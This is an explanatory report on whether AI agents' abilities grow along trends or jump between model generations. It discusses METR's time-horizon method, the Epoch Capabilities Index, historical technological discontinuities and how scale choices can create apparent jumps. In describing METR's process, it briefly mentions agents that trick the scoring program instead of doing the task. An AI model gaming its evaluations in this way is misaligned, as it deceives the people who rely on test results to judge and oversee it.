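# Do the abilities of AI agents advance gradually or in jumps between model generations?

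## What would count as a jump in what AI agents can do?

An AI agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works towards a goal through many steps and uses software tools. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals release new models every few months, and people disagree about whether agents' abilities grow along a fairly smooth trend or leap with each major new model. If progress follows a trend, developers and governments can use this year's agents to estimate roughly what next year's will do, but if it comes in leaps, they can learn much less about the next model from safety tests on the current one. In much of this argument, people use "jump" to mean several different things without distinguishing them.

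### Agents, generations and updates

A language model on its own takes in text or images and writes text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that gives the model tools (such as a web browser, a file system or a memory) and runs it in a loop. On each pass, the model reads the current state of the task and writes out an action, and the scaffold carries out the action and returns the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in similar terms, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a system as an agent only if it has such a loop. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a shorter definition that Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave at a company conference: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

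*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long office and professional jobs on a computer. In one task, the agent has to get an employee reimbursed for an expense. It reads a PDF tutorial on how claims work, opens an old reimbursement portal, finds the right amount among messy receipts, and traces the order through a Gmail inbox and a bank account. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes the claim. One of the records also contains an inconsistency that only the employee can clear up, so the agent should stop and ask. No single step is hard, but it is hard to keep track of the whole claim across four or five systems. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the benchmark's median task. In June 2026 the best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, though it earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

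An agent is a model plus a scaffold, so it can improve while the model stays the same. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it also updated the scaffold of its Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the two changes together made the agent finish web tasks 1.9 times as fast, so only part of that gain came from the new model.

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers, and as Bengio and colleagues describe, they alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied. Along the way they save copies, known as checkpoints, one of which the company releases to the public. A model generation is a new model that its developer presents as a successor, usually after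 new large-scale training, while a point update improves an existing line, often through more post-training. GPT-6 Astra fits the definition of a new generation well. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a new model is a jump, because companies choose them as they like. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* presents GPT-5.2 as a new "model family" and, in the same sentence, as part of the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two models that kept their old number. OpenAI documented the safety of GPT-6.1 Terra, released later that month, in an appendix to the system card of a model with a different name, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In November, less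 than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the next pair. Comparisons in Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) show that Sol had a 6.1 version before 6.2, while Astra went straight from 6 to 6.2.

A more serious problem than untidy labels is that version numbers may not reflect the size of an advance. Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from post-training, which can go into a point update. A ".2" release may therefore bring more than a new whole number, which may bring little on a given test. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, about seven points above the 65.7% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to about 40. (These scores should not be compared directly with the 20.6% from June, since the benchmark's strict and partial scores can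 differ by more than 30 points.) The gain in speed was perhaps a jump, but it is hard to say whether the gain in score was one without knowing how fast scores had been rising before.

Analysts therefore tend to ignore the labels and track the frontier, which is the best result any model has achieved by a given date. The frontier stays flat between releases and then steps up, even if the laboratories' unreleased checkpoints improve a little every day. The question is whether a step is larger than expected from the earlier pace of improvement.

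### Four things that people call a jump

Suppose a new best agent appears every three months, and researchers give each one a score. The score could be any real measure, such as an agent's time horizon (roughly, how long a human would need for the tasks it can complete) or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the first nine months, the best score rises by one point a month. After that, three futures are possible.

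| Month | Steady trend | Level shift | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 6 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 9 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 12 | 52 | 58 | 58 |
| 15 | 55 | 61 | 67 |
| 18 | 58 | 64 | 76 |
| 21 | 61 | 67 | 85 |

In a level shift, the month-12 model scores 58 instead of the 52 expected from the trend, and its successors still gain one point a month. Each later score therefore arrives six months early. In a change of slope, the pace rises, to three points a month in this example. The lead over the old trend grows from six months at month 12 to two years by month 21, and it keeps growing.

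These two scenarios call for very different plans, but the month-12 score is 58 in both, so no one can tell from that release alone which has begun. Telling them apart takes at least one more release. Real scores are noisy, so in practice it takes several.

The other two kinds of jump can happen without any departure from the steady column. One is the crossing of a practical threshold. An accounts department might find that when an agent scores below 55, correcting its claims takes longer than filing them by hand. The department would then give agents no claims at month 12 and nearly all of them at month 15, although the score rose by three points, as it had every quarter. Thresholds in safety policies work in a similar way. Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its own framework, and that designation has consequences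 even if the last increase in ability was small. Crossing a threshold can matter a great deal, but it isn't evidence that ability jumped.

Public surprise depends on what people expected and when they last looked. In the steady column, someone who tries an agent at month 3, gives up on it, and returns at month 15 sees twelve points of progress at once, and a forecaster who expected half a point a month would be surprised by every release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" and closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). His remarks are evidence of how OpenAI saw the model and wanted others to see it, but the size of the step has to be measured.

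### Measuring a jump in months

For a level shift or a change of slope there is a natural unit: how much earlier progress the new model delivered at once. The idea comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that this research group kept extending until 2020. Its calculation, with months in place of years, is:

size of jump = (new score − last score) ÷ earlier gain per month − months since the last score

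For the model that scores 58 at month 12, this gives (58 − 49) ÷ 1 − 3, or six months. AI Impacts gives a more extreme example. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, a device that reaches 800 today represents 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. When growth is exponential, the calculation uses doublings instead. If a score has been doubling every six months and a model quadruples it after three, those two doublings equal twelve months of progress, so the jump is nine months.

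Smooth progress can produce a large one-day rise when releases are far apart, and subtracting the elapsed time keeps that rise from counting as a jump. Suppose that no new model appeared between month 9 and month 21 in the steady column. The frontier would then rise by twelve points in a day, but the size of the jump would be zero because the trend predicts a twelve-point rise over those twelve months. AI Impacts (2019) says in its account of the method that a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress does not count.

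The formula is less objective than it looks, because someone has to decide what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts used the average rate between the first and last points of a chosen stretch of data, and its researchers judged by eye where the stretch began and whether growth was linear or exponential. After a run of fast points, they could also decide that a faster trend had started. In the change-of-slope column, an analyst who keeps the old rate finds another six-month jump at every release after month 9, while one who adopts the new rate at once finds a single jump followed by ordinary progress.

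The choice of curve can matter even more. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warship sizes had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

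### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts did this work to estimate how often technologies jump ahead of their trends, as a base rate for arguments about AI. The group gathered around ninety suggestions, some through a public bounty and some by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends, and studied 38 trends in detail. It called a jump substantial if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equaled at least a hundred. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it.

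AI Impacts found that 20 of the 38 trends had at least one substantial jump and 15 had a large one. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust. Just ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. These jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the data.

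The 32% is best treated as an upper bound, because the researchers say they looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, and a random sample would presumably contain fewer jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate tally on the forum LessWrong, counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would also qualify as large and robust, as the tally assumes, the rate is 8%.

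Whether an advance counts as a jump depends a good deal on the measure. The telegraph cable of 1858 was a jump of about two thousand years of progress for short messages, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram but not clearly ahead in cost. Across the whole collection, Grace counted an average of 4.6 substantial jumps in each trend that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in each of the others. If AI is at all similar, a benchmark for one narrow skill should jump more often than a broad measure of ability, so a jump on a narrow benchmark would be weak evidence of a jump in broad ability.

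An advance's fame did not reliably indicate a jump. Penicillin produced no jump in any syphilis statistic that the group examined, and the two AI cases showed no jump either. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that, in Grace's words, "a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 is eye-catching".

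The first transatlantic flight, on the other hand, was a large jump that grew out of smooth progress. Aircraft had been getting steadily faster and flying steadily further since 1903, but their speed couldn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one of them had the range to fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one crossed in 1919, the record speed jumped by an amount that reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement.

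This historical evidence is of limited use for judging AI agents because AI Impacts recorded only jumps of ten years or more. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would mean a model that handles tasks more than 100,000 times as long as expected. The current debate is about much smaller jumps, of a few months to a year or two, which the study did not look for. Still, the study makes it unreasonable to dismiss large jumps as unheard of or to treat them as the normal way technology advances.

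In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, record temperatures for superconductors were rising by 0.4 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Faster progress does not always follow a jump, however. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The ship Great Eastern kept its record for about forty years.

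### Gradual progress can be fast

In the long dispute over how AI will overtake humans, Paul Christiano has argued for a gradual course and Eliezer Yudkowsky for a sudden one. These positions used to be called "slow" and "fast" take-off, which caused confusion because gradual progress can be fast. Progress is gradual to the extent that the past predicts the next step, however large that step is.

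Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. They also report that in early 2026 agents could reliably do some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The two figures agree rather well, since doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. If that growth continued at a perfectly steady rate for seven years, twelve doublings would multiply half an hour by 4,096, to about 2,000 hours, or one person's full working year. There would still be no jump by the definition used here, because every model along the way would be on trend.

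A leap of a given size also counts as fewer months of progress when the trend is faster. A model that can handle tasks twice as long as the trend predicted is seven months ahead if the doubling time is seven months, but only three and a half months ahead if the doubling time is half that. The Pyramid of Djoser is an example from a very slow trend. It was 62.5 metres tall, less than five times the previous record of about 13 metres, but it counts as more than a thousand years of progress because earlier builders had needed seven thousand years to get from five metres to thirteen.

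## How is agents' ability measured, and can the scale create a jump?

The examples so far used a score on which every point meant the same amount of ability, but no existing test of AI agents is known to work that way. An ordinary improvement can look like a jump on a part of the scale where points take little added ability to gain, and a real jump can go unnoticed where they take a lot. The two most cited measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, both depend on assumptions about how to turn test results into a number, and those assumptions affect how large the gap between two models looks.

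### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This measure expresses an agent's ability in human working time, which most people understand more easily than a percentage on an unfamiliar test. If an agent's 50% time horizon is two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours.

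According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt a task, but that METR has no usable times for 29% of its tasks and uses an expert's estimate for those.

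For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists 66 very short software actions, 157 mostly longer tasks from the HCAST collection, and five research-engineering tasks from the RE-Bench collection. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on every task in the suite. Each run either passes or fails. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and check that the token budget (the amount of text the agent may read and write) was large enough. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

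Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to human time:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

This formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted on a chart where each doubling of task length takes up the same width. The curve falls from nearly 100% success on short tasks to nearly 0% on long ones. METR chooses the horizon and slope that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

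Suppose an agent attempts three tasks at each of four lengths, six times each, so that there are 18 runs per length.

| Human time | Successes in 18 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 11% |

A curve with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 passes through all four points. For the four-hour tasks, for example, it gives 1 ÷ (1 + 4 ÷ 2), or one third. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the tasks takes two hours. Its 80% horizon is half an hour, since 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 ÷ 2) is 0.8. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 2 would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

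METR fits a curve with only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement of reliability. METR (2026) notes that an agent can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on very long tasks. In its example, a few more successes on 16-hour tasks would flatten the curve, making it drop below 80% at a shorter task length.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had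 mixed results on the rest.

That pattern also means that repeated runs provide less information than they seem to. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, all of an agent's attempts at a task would end the same way about 60% of the time. In METR's data, the figure was 83%. Running an agent again on a task it always fails adds little information, so the precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

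The human in the comparison is new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the code would often need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people who set the human times are a small, unrepresentative group.

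These are good reasons not to equate an eight-hour horizon with an employee's day of work, but they matter less for detecting jumps. If every agent's horizon on messy tasks is a tenth of its horizon on clean ones, a model that doubles the horizon on clean tasks also doubles it on messy ones. But if a new model improves only on clean tasks, METR's suite would show a jump that employers would not see.

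### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, another research group, combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models into one scale. Most models have taken only a minority of the tests, so a simple average would reward a model for having skipped the hard ones. Epoch instead estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, using this formula:

benchmark score = logistic(discrimination × (model capability − benchmark difficulty))

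The logistic function turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A benchmark's discrimination is how much a small difference in capability changes the score. Epoch searches for the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the known scores at once. METR's formula is nearly the same, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the capability.

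Suppose a benchmark has a discrimination of 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit below that difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A rise from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. These amounts depend on the logistic function, which Epoch chose because it is the convention. A straight line with the same slope at 50% would give different amounts.

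| Rise in benchmark score | Gain in capability with a logistic curve | Gain in capability with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

*General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) points out that the index's designers tried both a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two explained the scores about equally well (R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so we can't tell from the data which is right. But if a developer's next three models score 73%, 88% and 95%, the logistic curve shows steady progress and the straight line shows a marked slowdown.

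Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall picture. The models' ranks alone, without the sizes of the gaps between them, correlate with the index at about 0.97, so a chart of several years looks much the same whether it uses ranks or the index. But identifying a jump depends on the size of the gap between one model and the next, which a different curve could change.

### Does a leap have a fixed size?

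Lewis argues from problems like this one that saying how big an advance was requires an interval scale, and that no current measure of AI capability is one. On an interval scale, a step of one unit always means the same amount. In Celsius, for example, going from 1 to 2 degrees is as much of an increase as going from 30 to 31.

If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better. For a test result to show ability, it has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to reflect what people care about. Both relationships can be loose if the aim is only to rank people, but measuring the size of a difference requires them to be nearly as strict as physical laws. Sprinting meets that standard, since someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as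 a professional. Football doesn't, because although a coach can time a player's sprints and test their ball control, there is no natural unit for how much better Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional.

Lewis illustrates the problem with two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's own horizon. If ability were proportional to the horizon in minutes, this one version update would have brought more progress than all the earlier history of computing.

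On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much smaller. The horizon doubled 6.2 times between OpenAI's GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 added another 1.3 doublings, about a fifth as much. Lewis also finds that a model with twice the horizon solves about six percentage points more of METR's tasks, so the step amounts to roughly eight points. All three descriptions are based on the same test results.

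Lewis concedes that this example is a little unfair, because Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend and close to the limit of what METR could measure. But on an exponential curve, every doubling adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined, whether from four hours to eight or from eight to sixteen. So if a new agent gains more hours than all its predecessors together, that alone isn't evidence of a jump.

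The logarithmic scale is arguably the more natural one, because people take much longer as problems get harder for them. A child who has memorized the multiplication tables can answer a question from them in a second, while someone without the training might need weeks for a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. Research on human test-taking suggests that less able people take a multiple of the time that abler people need, and METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks from METR's code. On this view, exponential growth in time horizons partly reflects how human working time rises with difficulty, and growth in AI's underlying ability may be closer to linear.

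The best argument for counting in hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an agent that can take on jobs twice as long might be worth twice as much. The evidence for that is weak so far, because engineers' measured productivity with AI has improved much less than horizons have. Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI slowed them down by 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by 20%.

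### Could the tests have bent the trend?

Both the time horizon and the Epoch index show progress speeding up in 2024. Lewis suggests that both may contain the same distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real change of slope than it looks, even though the two groups use different data.

METR's suite is roughly two tests in sequence, very short software actions followed by HCAST tasks. A long task resembles a chain of short steps that must all go right, so a small improvement on each step makes a larger difference to the whole task. HCAST tasks should therefore separate models more sharply than the short actions do. An agent that improved at a constant rate would then gain points slowly on the short actions and faster on the HCAST tasks. The short actions make up about the first quarter of the total score, and the acceleration begins at about that point.

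The mix of benchmarks in the Epoch index also changed. Many of those from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. New reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, were particularly good at these. Lewis estimates that the newer benchmarks have about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones. Adding tests that suit reasoning models may by itself have made progress look faster.

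Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if progress really accelerated and Epoch's method correctly allowed for the benchmarks' higher discrimination. WeirdML, which has lower discrimination, showed no acceleration. That fits the theory, but a single benchmark is weak evidence. The arrival of reasoning models is also an obvious reason why progress might really have accelerated. Lewis's explanation mainly weakens the claim that two independent measures confirmed the acceleration.

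### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found a more specific fault in the time-horizon scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and let difficulty follow a flexible curve, called a spline, as human time increased. They estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from which of 26 AI models passed it.

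The curve rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. For an AI model, a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder than one that takes two minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase and they look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks they had held back, and the curves predicted success better than a version of METR's method on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era.

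The scale can create a jump here. A model only slightly better than its predecessor can cross most of the flat stretch at once, so its horizon rises several-fold with little change in what it can do. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that the difference in ability between AIs with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons may be quite small.

METR's published horizons largely avoid this problem because METR's method assumes a straight line, which smooths over the flat stretch and produces something close to a chart of ability. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model directly, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the two sets of numbers were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. Their own corrected horizons matched less closely. A more accurate measurement of the time horizon would show a bigger but less meaningful leap in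 those years.

The flat stretch does not invalidate the whole scale. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimated task difficulty by a related method, found that a linear fit to the logarithm of the time humans take explained 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their curves nearly match METR's for the strongest models in their data. But they warn that there might be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks longer than a day, and nobody can know before testing agents on such tasks.

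### Uncertain human times

METR treats the length of each task as a known quantity, although many lengths rest on a few attempts or on an expert's guess. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. In November 2026, a LessWrong contributor calculated what this uncertainty does to the results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of the frontier horizon moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons themselves moved far more:

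- Including the uncertainty in human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.
- Counting the attempts in which people failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If METR's testers were all twice as slow as they should have been, every task would appear twice as long and every agent's horizon would double. The trend line on a logarithmic chart would move up, but its slope and the size of any jump, measured in doublings, would stay the same. An error that affects some tasks more than others is worse because it can change both. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished sooner. If so, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, which would compress the top of the scale, and growth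 at the frontier would be faster than METR's chart shows.

### When the tasks run out

Estimates are most uncertain for the newest and strongest agents, the ones people want to judge. The LessWrong discussion *How to game the METR plot* cites an early estimate for Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The later estimate for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, lies well inside that range, but this does not mean the two models might be equally good. The intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about whether METR picked representative tasks, and some of that uncertainty cancels out when the models are compared because both faced the same tasks.

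A new model can be unusually strong on a few of the tasks, which can distort its measured gain over the previous model. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of its suite, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other models' horizons generally changed by 5% to 10%. If Opus 4.5's did too, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shrinks from 1.3 doublings to roughly half a doubling.

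Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, the set of five research-engineering tasks. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one task and from 25–50% to 86–100% on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimization problems like these. So the improvement was probably real, but a handful of tasks had so much influence that a gain in one kind of work produced a large gain on the general scale.

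The shape of the curve causes another problem at the top of the scale. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a strong agent occasionally fails one, the fitted curve has to become flatter to allow for it. With no tasks beyond 30 hours to hold down the far end, a flatter curve reaches 50% later. METR tested this by changing its data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The agent's results were now strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. (Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.)

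A benchmark is saturated when the strongest models solve so much of it that it can no longer distinguish between them. To keep ahead of this, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

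By June, METR could no longer determine from these tests alone how capable the strongest models were. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on extra information from Anthropic. When a test is saturated, a very large jump and a modest one can produce almost the same score, so a result consistent with the trend does little to rule out a jump.

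The remedy is to write harder tasks, but that changes the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update METR published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Few people can spend weeks on a timed test, so the lengths of the longer tasks depend more on estimates. If testers measured an old model on the old suite and a new model on the new one, part of the gap between their scores could come from the change of tasks.

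### Which comparisons can be trusted?

Rank order is the most reliable part of these measurements. An agent that clearly beats another on the same broad set of tasks is probably more capable, whichever curve the analyst uses. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with a quite different formula, in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need, on a large collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two gave very similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

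Rough comparisons of gaps are also possible. Lewis accepts that, even without a unit of democracy, people can sensibly say that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. In the same way, the gap in ability between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 is plainly larger than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Gaps of similar size, such as those between successive frontier models, are harder to compare.

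The most useful measure of a jump is how many months ahead of the earlier trend a model is. This measure does not depend on the test's units, because the same trend curve reaches a given agent's level on the same date whether an analyst plots it in hours, doublings or tasks solved. Lewis's objection therefore has much less force against the claim that a model is "four months ahead of trend" than against the claim that it is "twice as capable".

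The number of months by which an agent is ahead of the earlier trend still depends on which curve the analyst fits to that trend, as it did for the steamship Great Eastern. Suppose the frontier horizon was one hour at month 0, two hours at month 4 and four hours at month 8, and a new agent reaches eight hours at month 12. On a logarithmic scale, the agent is exactly on trend, because the horizon has kept doubling every four months. An analyst who instead draws a straight line in hours, using the average gain over the first eight months, would expect only 5.5 hours at month 12 and would conclude that the agent is almost seven months ahead, a jump produced entirely by the choice of scale.

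In this example, the earlier points favour the logarithmic scale, because one, two and four hours do not lie on a straight line. The real data favour it too. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours did. But past data cannot fully settle which curve to use. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found four trend shapes that fitted METR's newer results about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so a model could be ahead of one curve and behind another.

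The definition of the measure also has to stay fixed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Even small corrections can matter. In March 2026, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, and the fix lowered some recent results by up to 20%. Comparing an uncorrected score for a new model with a corrected score for an old one would have shown a small jump caused by the mistake.

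## What do the trends since 2019 show?

METR has published its time-horizon trend three times, and the doubling time fell with each update, from about seven months in March 2025 to a little over four in January 2026 and about 3.6 in November 2026. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from how METR measured the trend rather than from better agents, because it changed its tasks between versions and the January figure leaves out the slower years before 2023.

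### METR's trend and its changing tasks

The seven-month figure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* covers models from 2019 to early 2025. The only models from before 2023 are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than a year apart. Three points can't show whether ability rose steadily between releases or jumped with each model, so the case for smooth progress depends mostly on the larger number of models since GPT-4.

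*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated in August 2025 that agents' time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the long run. Progress had sped up by perhaps half, but without "any very large jumps". GPT-5 reached a horizon of only a little over two hours. There had been reasonable arguments for much faster progress, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This expansion might have brought eight-hour horizons by that summer.

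Time Horizon 1.1 then raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and compared the doubling times from the old and new task sets.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not rerun the three oldest models, so the first row uses their original scores in both columns.)

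Most of the acceleration already appears on the original tasks, where growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as growth since 2019. Switching to the new tasks raises the measured growth rate since 2024 by another factor of 1.2, although the agents are largely the same.

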